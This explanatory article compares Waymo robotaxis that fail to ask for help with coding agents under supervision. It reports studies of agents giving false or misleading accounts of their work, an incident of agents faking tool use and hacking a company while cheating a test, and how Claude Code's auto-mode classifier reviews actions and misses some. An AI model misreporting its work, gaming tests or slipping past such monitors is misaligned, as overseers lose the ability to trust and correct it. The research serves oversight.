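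Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept driving. Engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars. It filed the recall in December, listing 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Local schools counted more cases. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. Waymo declined because it believed the software update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the district's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026). Cameras on the buses had recorded the violations, which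 continued after the recall. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) notes that schools in Atlanta reported another six.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public. The agency has yet to decide whether the update was inadequate. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

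The later incidents may not share one cause. The Austin case of 12 January, two months after the update, involved a wrong answer from a person, which a change to the car's priorities could not have prevented.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had similar trouble with freeway construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from spring 2026. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the report, the cars either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

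A car that does not recognise a construction zone cannot request help with it. The repeated cases on single days also show a risk of running the same software in every car. If one Waymo misreads a sign, other Waymos on the same road may well misread it too, whereas a second human driver would probably read it correctly. Parallel agents that run on the same model could likewise make the same mistakes.

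Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began returning them to freeways in late June. The changes improved recognition of construction zones and let assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. Even so, the company recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

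The state of California got involved after two incidents in early November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

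On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a department spokesman calls the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and says the cars repeatedly entered active work zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

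Waymo also filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall over closed freeway lanes still had no software fix at the end of the month, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now. The other recall, which concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

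None of this makes the cars more dangerous than human drivers overall, but a low crash rate does not mean that the cars ask for help whenever they need it. Waymo puts its rate of injury-causing crashes 82% below that of human drivers, and it reported no injuries or collisions from the closed lanes. Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin.

Waymo's freeway ban removed every car from the kind of road where the fault appeared, so the company did not have to predict which car would go wrong next. Developers can limit their agents in a similar way, by removing every agent's access to a live database while looking for the cause of a problem.

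### How much asking can help

A request for help prevents a mistake only if the car makes the request and the person gets the answer right. For the situations that a car would get wrong on its own, the number of mistakes left is

mistakes = n × (1 − p) + n × p × e

Here n is the number of such situations, p is the share in which the car asks for help, and e is the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 situations, the car asks in 95% of them, and 2% of the answers are wrong. The car makes 50 mistakes without asking and another 19 after bad advice. Neither perfect answers nor more assistants would prevent the 50 mistakes made without asking, though hiring more assistants might give each person time to answer more carefully.

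To reduce the silent failures, Waymo would have to make the cars ask for help more readily. They would then also ask more often when they were already right, which would take up assistants' time and lower fan-out. Each unnecessary question also gives a person a chance to replace a correct decision with a wrong one, as may have happened in Austin. The formula leaves out those mistakes, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of asking.

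How often a car fails to ask for help when it should is hard to measure from request logs, because these failures leave no request and someone has to notice them another way. Waymo found the first school-bus case itself, but the bus cameras supplied much of the later evidence, and the highway patrol incident became widely known through video on social media. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, asks how many other problems have received a quick software fix with no recall or news story. There are therefore probably more cases than the known ones.

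Still, a robotaxi makes its mistakes on public roads. Police officers and other drivers can see a car pass a school bus's stop arm, bus cameras can record it, and anyone who knows traffic law can tell that it is wrong. A coding agent usually works in private files, and the person who assigned the task may be the only one who checks the result. That person has less reason to look closely if the agent has reported that everything works.

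## Coding agents that report work they did not do

Developers usually learn the outcome of a coding agent's task from its closing message. Following every step would take too long, especially with several agents at work, so developers often rely on this message to decide whether to accept the result or look at it more closely. The message can be wrong even about facts that are plain in the agent's own records, such as which files it opened.

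Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents report work they did not do. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. Twelve AI models completed 1,140 runs in total, and the researchers compared each agent's account of its review with a record of the files it had opened.

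### How a transcript shows what an agent opened

Each folder contained between one and four defects that the researchers had planted.

| Task | Files | Defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
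| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A bulk request checks permission only for the first account |
| Sign-off of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains a wrong step |
| Planning brief from a team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success although part of it has failed for weeks |

The agents could have read every file, since even the largest folder filled only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight commercial models. The prompts did not pressure the agents to cheat. They also included an instruction to describe how the agent had scoped its review, which gave every agent an obvious place to mention files it had skipped.

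An agent sees a file's contents only when it uses a tool, such as a command that prints or searches the file. The transcript records each tool use and the text that came back. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if a tool's output included at least one line that occurs in no other file in the folder. The file's name in a directory listing was not enough. The rule is generous, since one such line was enough to count the whole file as opened, and files opened by subagents counted too.

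Another AI model then received the agent's report and the list of unopened files. It sorted the reports on incomplete reviews into those that disclosed the gap, those that omitted it and those that falsely claimed a complete review. When the researchers repeated this step eight times, 91% of the reports received the same verdict every time. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only omitted the gap, so the combined figure for both is more reliable than either figure alone.

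### Unopened files and missed defects

The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). Of the 774 reports from those runs, 409 claimed a complete review, 213 did not mention the unopened files and 152 disclosed them. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. These groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, and that misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

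A supervisor doesn't know in advance which reviews are incomplete, so it's more useful to calculate how many of the reports that look complete are misleading. If none of the 366 complete reviews came with an admission of a gap, the supervisor would have seen 988 reports that looked complete, and 622 of them (63%) would have been misleading.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other claims were harder to catch. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one had never opened 85 of the modules. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 stated in one report that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

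The planted defects show what the gaps cost.

| Type of run | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Did not mention the gap | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Runs in which the agent falsely claimed completeness missed defects about 1.8 times as often as runs in which it opened every file. Most of this difference probably arose because the agents had not read the relevant code. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% when they had not. The 1.8-fold ratio also pools tasks of very different difficulty, so it is only a rough guide to how many more defects a run with a false claim is likely to miss.

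The runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where defects were hard to find. An honest report is therefore useful because it shows the supervisor where to look, not because it indicates better work.

Even the runs that opened every file missed nearly a third of the defects. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a flawed step and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the flawed step correctly without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory.

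These rates should not be applied to coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and scattered the evidence because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used only five tasks and did not test newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the tasks resemble ordinary reviews, and to report honestly, the agents only had to admit what they had skipped.

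### What changed when agents had to use subagents

An obvious remedy is to divide the reading among several agents. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues gave six Claude and GPT models the same five tasks. They required the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
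| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |
| Reports that admitted a gap, out of 600 | 66 | 12 |

The reviews became more thorough, and the total number of misleading reports fell by a third. Under the same assumption as before, the share of complete-looking reports that were misleading fell from 52% to 31%. Delegation helped the supervisor, but the problem remained large.

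However, admissions nearly disappeared. Among reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The rise came from the Claude models, because the GPT models were already close to 100%. One possible reason is that the main agent passes on its subagents' claims without checking them, a weakness Anthropic has acknowledged in Claude Opus 5.

The incomplete reviews in the two halves of the experiment differ in kind, so they don't establish that delegation makes agents less honest. Subagents probably closed many of the large gaps that an agent working alone would have noticed and admitted, which would leave small gaps that are easier to overlook.

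### Why other studies give different rates

Published rates of false reporting run from about 2% to more than 80%, and much of the spread comes from what each study counts.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that agents claimed success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps for shopping, email and payments. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o. The figure excludes two kinds of agent whose reports were uninformative because they always claimed success when they finished. It also excludes runs that stopped without reporting a status.

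Counting only failures makes the problem look more common than it would be for a user. Advani also examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with newer models. False success made up 35.6% of the failures but only 6.2% of all conversations, because most conversations succeeded.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked a sample of 435 work reports from developers' real coding sessions against the agents' records. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). This measure is much broader than Advani's because it includes wrong details in reports on successful work. In one case, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when the actual total was 10.

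Another agent made a larger error of the same kind. It merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. The tests were real, but they could not check which repository received the code.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, so at most 18% of sessions had such an episode. Because the method relies on developers' objections, it cannot detect a false report that the developer believed. Objections became less frequent over time, but the share about inaccurate reports grew, so agents may be improving faster at coding than at describing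 what they have done.

The research organisation Transluce set a much higher bar and counted only severe misreporting, which it found in roughly 2% of sessions.

| Study | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Advani, simulated apps | Failed tasks with a reported status | 75.8% |
| Advani, customer service | Failed conversations | 35.6% |
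| Advani, customer service | All conversations | 6.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Real work reports | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections | 22.58% |
| Transluce | Sessions, severe cases only | about 2% |

The studies also treat successful work differently. Advani's method cannot find a false report on a successful task. Smyth and colleagues did not consider whether the task succeeded, so a run that found every defect would still count as misleading if its report claimed that the agent had opened files it had not. Strictly, many cases in their study and in that of Yang and colleagues are inaccurate reports on partly or wholly successful work, a wider category than false success.

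The figures from real sessions are the most relevant to a supervisor of ordinary coding agents. They suggest that small inaccuracies are routine and that severe misreporting is uncommon but far from negligible. At a rate of 2%, someone who runs 50 sessions a day would see about one severe case daily. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the inaccuracies between these extremes would matter to the person who receives the report.

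### Why agents make false claims

Most researchers who try to explain false reports attribute them to training. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) scores an agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim can score as high as real work and higher than an honest account of partial work. Agents then have an incentive to skip steps in long, tedious tasks, because claiming to have done the work takes almost no effort.

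Smyth and colleagues describe another way training could go wrong. If the training tasks were short enough for agents to finish every time, completing a task and reporting it complete always happened together. The two would differ only later, on longer tasks, so agents could make false claims even though no grader had rewarded one.

Neither account has strong direct support. The best evidence is that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI therefore included impossible tasks in the training of its next main model, GPT-5, and rewarded it for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps a model that learns to admit that a task is impossible does not learn to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one. A direct test, which Smyth and colleagues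 did not attempt, would train the same model twice, once with a grader that checks the transcript and once with a grader that reads only the report.

More capable models don't seem to avoid this problem. Within the Claude and GPT families, they were about as likely as the others to give a misleading report when they had left files unopened. In Advani's customer-service data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had the highest rate, claiming success in 79% of its failures. In its written reasoning, it tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

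Many false reports look more like careless inference than concealment. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and tests. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next attempt. An agent could make this mistake without an incentive to deceive, by treating a limited test as proof of a broader result. The 339 claims all come from disputes in which the agent conceded, so they may not be typical.

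### Why a queue of requests doesn't help

When a coding agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, the report looks the same as a true one. The agent stops, its status changes to finished, and its summary describes work it did not do. A supervisor who works through a queue of help requests will not find the error there, because the agent did not ask for help. Robotaxis that misread a construction zone also fail to ask for help, but they do not send the supervisor a false report that the closed lane is open.

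In the earlier example, ten agents produce 20 reports an hour. At the rate Yang and colleagues found, seven or eight of those reports would contain at least one false or unsupported claim, while the queue of requests might be empty. Many of those claims would be harmless, but the supervisor can't tell which ones without checking.

Correcting a false report also takes time. In the disputes that Yang and colleagues traced, the user needed an average of 4.3 further turns to deal with the problem, with a median of three. The agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, which excludes the time the user spent reading, thinking and typing. If the supervisor of ten agents challenged two reports an hour, the corrections would add eight or nine turns an hour. In the fan-out formula, this extra interaction time reduces the number of agents one person can supervise.

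Users seem to know that they miss some failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated descriptions of 23 kinds of failure, including agents that report actions they never took. The kinds they rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had not. Experience may teach users what to look for, or people who miss a failure may not know they have experienced it. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, with only 14 to 17 people rating each kind, so they don't show how often users miss a false report.

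### Automatic checks of agents' reports

Checking every report by hand would use up much of the time that agents save, so several researchers have tried to automate the checking. A common approach is to give another AI model the record of a task and ask whether the agent completed it. Advani found that this worked poorly. He scored each method by how often it ranked a false success as more suspicious than a true one, where 50% is no better than chance. None of the five AI judges scored above 65% on the customer-service conversations, even with the full specification of the task. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success.

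Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained them on labelled examples to recognise patterns of words, and they scored about 83%. If a supervisor could inspect only the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the simple program would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of the flagged conversations would still be false alarms. The programs depended heavily on the vocabulary of the subject they were trained on. When Advani trained one on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the score fell to about 69%.

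FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, picks out the checkable claims in an agent's report, compares each one with the agent's earlier actions and their results, and quotes the evidence for its verdict. It looks for the kinds of error that the researchers had found in real disputes, such as a test result from an older version of the code.

FaithDetector had a macro-F1 score of 93.06% on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. The same model scored 80.42% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims in the report. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for false and true claims. Each F1 score combines recall (the share of the target claims that the detector finds) with precision (the share of its picks that are correct).

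The average overstates how well FaithDetector catches false claims, because true claims are more common and easier to recognise. For false claims alone, its F1 score was 88.91%. It found 87% of them, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The published percentages imply that the reports contained roughly 480 false claims and that FaithDetector raised about 460 alarms. A supervisor who checked only those alarms would look at one claim in five and miss about 60 false ones. That would save a lot of checking, but it would hardly be enough for work where a single false claim could be disastrous.

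FaithDetector would probably perform worse in everyday use than it did in this test. The researchers scored it only on claims they had labelled themselves, so a false claim they overlooked could not count against it. They also excluded claims that the records could not settle, which a supervisor would still have to deal with. All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and sessions on private company code may differ.

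FaithDetector also raises alarms over reasonable inferences. One agent reported that installing some software had created a particular file, as that installation normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. A supervisor who sees many such alarms may stop taking them seriously.

These checks also depend on honest transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool use. Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal the faking, because newer models write down less of their reasoning. Transformer quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak as "deeply worried" by that trend. Yang and colleagues write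 that agents trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

### Requiring evidence before an agent can finish

Preventing false claims may be easier than detecting them. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested this with agents that designed mechanical parts by writing code. Software could measure each finished part exactly, so the researchers knew whether a claim of success was true. Four models made 156 attempts in each version of the experiment.

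When the agents wrote the code in one go, 14.1% of attempts produced a part that looked valid but was wrong, and the agent declared it finished. In another version, the agents could run their code and see the part's measurements, and they had to see those of the final design before finishing. They did not see the correct answers, but the share of attempts that ended with a wrong part declared finished fell to 3.2%.

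Most of the improvement seems to come from requiring agents to measure the final version of a part before declaring it finished, rather than from the measurements alone. In a further comparison, agents received the same measurements but could skip the final one. They wrongly declared a part finished in 14 of 156 attempts, compared with 5 when the final measurement was compulsory. There were only 13 different parts, but the result held up in a statistical test that allowed for this.

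Developers can adopt the same rule where an automated check exists. For example, they can prevent an agent from marking a task as finished until the tests have run on the final version of the code. For a file review, the tool could attach a list of unopened files to the report, which would have exposed most of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench. The list would not have caught the agents that opened a flawed proof and approved it. No measurement can show whether a feature is what the customer wanted.

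## Claude Code's permission prompts: requests that people stop reading

An agent that never asks for help leaves its supervisor unsure when to step in, but constant requests cause trouble too. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its users before almost everything it did. In this setting, now called Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but asks before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It then waits for the user to approve or reject the proposed action. As a result, users could not start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

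A Waymo car usually contacts a person because its software has encountered an ambiguous situation. In Manual mode, Claude Code requests permission for certain types of action, even when nothing about the action is in doubt. Running tests for the tenth time that morning requires permission, just as deleting a folder does, unless the user has added a rule to allow it. Nearly all the requests are therefore about harmless actions, and a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of them a day.

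Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. For example, a request to run the script "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Eighty of the reports involved automatic approval. The paper explains that some users turn the prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

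### How often people say yes

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove that anyone is careless, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a person who reads every prompt will still approve 97% of them.

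Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap has nothing to do with attention, since people can dislike a plan that is safe. A plan also lets them judge the agent's approach, which a request to run one command usually doesn't. The gap fits the reasons developers give for stepping in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in over a risky or destructive command.

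The same survey also provides more direct evidence that people approve requests without reading them. In it, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, so care with code does not seem to carry over to prompts. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may hear about more incidents. Volunteers were describing their own habits, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

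Anthropic found that 62% of its users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A user can click "don't ask again" out of momentary impatience and grant a lasting permission.

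### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested whether people read the prompts by planting a request they should refuse. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions.

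The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, and the other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the human and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

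Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have approved commands more readily than a developer would with a live customer database. This seems unlikely to reverse the result, because even developers three times as alert as the testers would have caught about 41%, less than half of auto mode's share. A more serious problem is that the comparison omits false alarms, so a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured false alarms separately in March, when an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 actions taken from its employees' work.

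Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested.

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. They also treated the actions differently, as 88% allowed a call to the airport but only 21% allowed a public post about the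 trip.

Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher rate. More than a third of the prompts should have been refused, every prompt described the action in plain language, and participants spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions. The unwanted actions were also milder than a command that destroys data, and some participants may have been happy to allow them. The experiment can't show which change helped, but it suggests that Anthropic's low figure depends considerably on the prompts and how many there were.

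### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records from Claude Code to examine how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

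Both numbers can rise because interrupting partly replaces approving. A user who is asked to approve every step can redirect the agent by rejecting its next request. With the prompts off, the user has to watch the agent and interrupt when it goes wrong, much as FleetScape's pilots took over a drone by hand.

Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The averages also don't show that the people who turned off the prompts were the ones who interrupted. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also becomes less practical with more agents, since a developer who follows one of ten closely leaves the other nine unwatched.

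Questions from the agent are more useful in that situation because nobody has to be watching. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. In 35% of cases the agent offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it needed a password or other access.

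Such questions are more like a robotaxi's request than a permission prompt, because the agent lacks something the person can supply. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Each action goes through a fixed sequence, with a few exceptions for especially sensitive files and commands:

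1. If the user has written a rule that allows the action, forbids it or requires a prompt, that rule applies.
2. Otherwise, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder without review.
3. A second AI model, called the classifier, reviews everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

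The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, which might contain hostile instructions. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. If the user has said "don't push", it also blocks attempts to upload the code, but shortening a long conversation can remove that message and, with it, the protection.

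The version of the classifier that Anthropic described in March worked in two stages. A quick, cautious filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The classifier then reasoned at more length about the flagged actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, this raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to tidy up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because edits to project files bypass the classifier.

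If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt. Approving the action switches auto mode back on. After a block, the agent may also ask the user directly. In a session with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

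This fallback applies only when the classifier stops an action. If the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous command, the supervisor gets no request, as happened with the Waymos that failed to recognise a construction zone.

### Whether automatic approval removes human judgment

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that working with AI agents weakens the attention and skill people need to supervise them. People who rarely have to intervene lose track of what the system is doing and are least prepared when something unusual happens. On this view, handing approvals to another model makes the problem worse, because the user has even less reason to follow the work.

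For routine commands, a convincing reply is that there was little human judgment left to remove. Anthropic's testers approved 910 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. A prompt that people click through gives them a false sense of control and makes them look responsible for a decision that nobody really made.

The testers' failure may be a reason to design better requests rather than proof that human review is useless. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent complete a logical unit of work before showing the user all the changes together. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether supervisors catch them, as Anthropic did once with each tester. An employer could do this regularly and treat a missed error as a sign that someone needs a break. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to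 judge performance.

Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who already check every action closely, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But people may not know whether they review actions carefully. Many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were careless with permission prompts even though they were careful with code.

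A sensible compromise is to let the classifier handle routine commands and keep a few prompts for serious ones, which Claude Code's rules already permit. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. But users have to choose these prompts sparingly. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the agent's 199 requests to go beyond the task. This group blocked less of the agent's overreach than the people who had to approve everything.

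In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. He notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which works even when neither a person nor a classifier notices the mistake.

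### What makes a request worth sending

Remote assistance for vehicles works best when requests are rare, a person can answer them in seconds, and the answer is likely to matter. Permission prompts for coding agents often meet none of these conditions, and the fan-out formula accounts for only part of the problem.

Suppose an agent works for 40 seconds between prompts and a careful user needs 20 seconds to judge each one. Fan-out is then (40 + 20) / 20, or 3 agents. If the user clicks "yes" after 2 seconds without reading, the formula gives (40 + 2) / 2, or 21. The formula counts only time, so skipping the reading raises fan-out just as faster judgment would. A developer who seems to manage 20 agents comfortably in Manual mode may have stopped reading the prompts.

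Making requests less frequent raises fan-out without that sacrifice. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The agent in the example would then run for 360 seconds at a time, and a user who still took 20 seconds over each request could handle 19 agents. That figure excludes the time to review the finished work.

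Filtering also makes each request more likely to matter. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. In Manual mode, the user might have to read 1,000 prompts to find it. At the error rates Anthropic measured in March, the classifier would flag about four harmless commands and catch the dangerous one 83% of the time. A developer who received only the flagged commands would read about five requests for every 1,000 commands, and roughly one in six of those requests would be dangerous.

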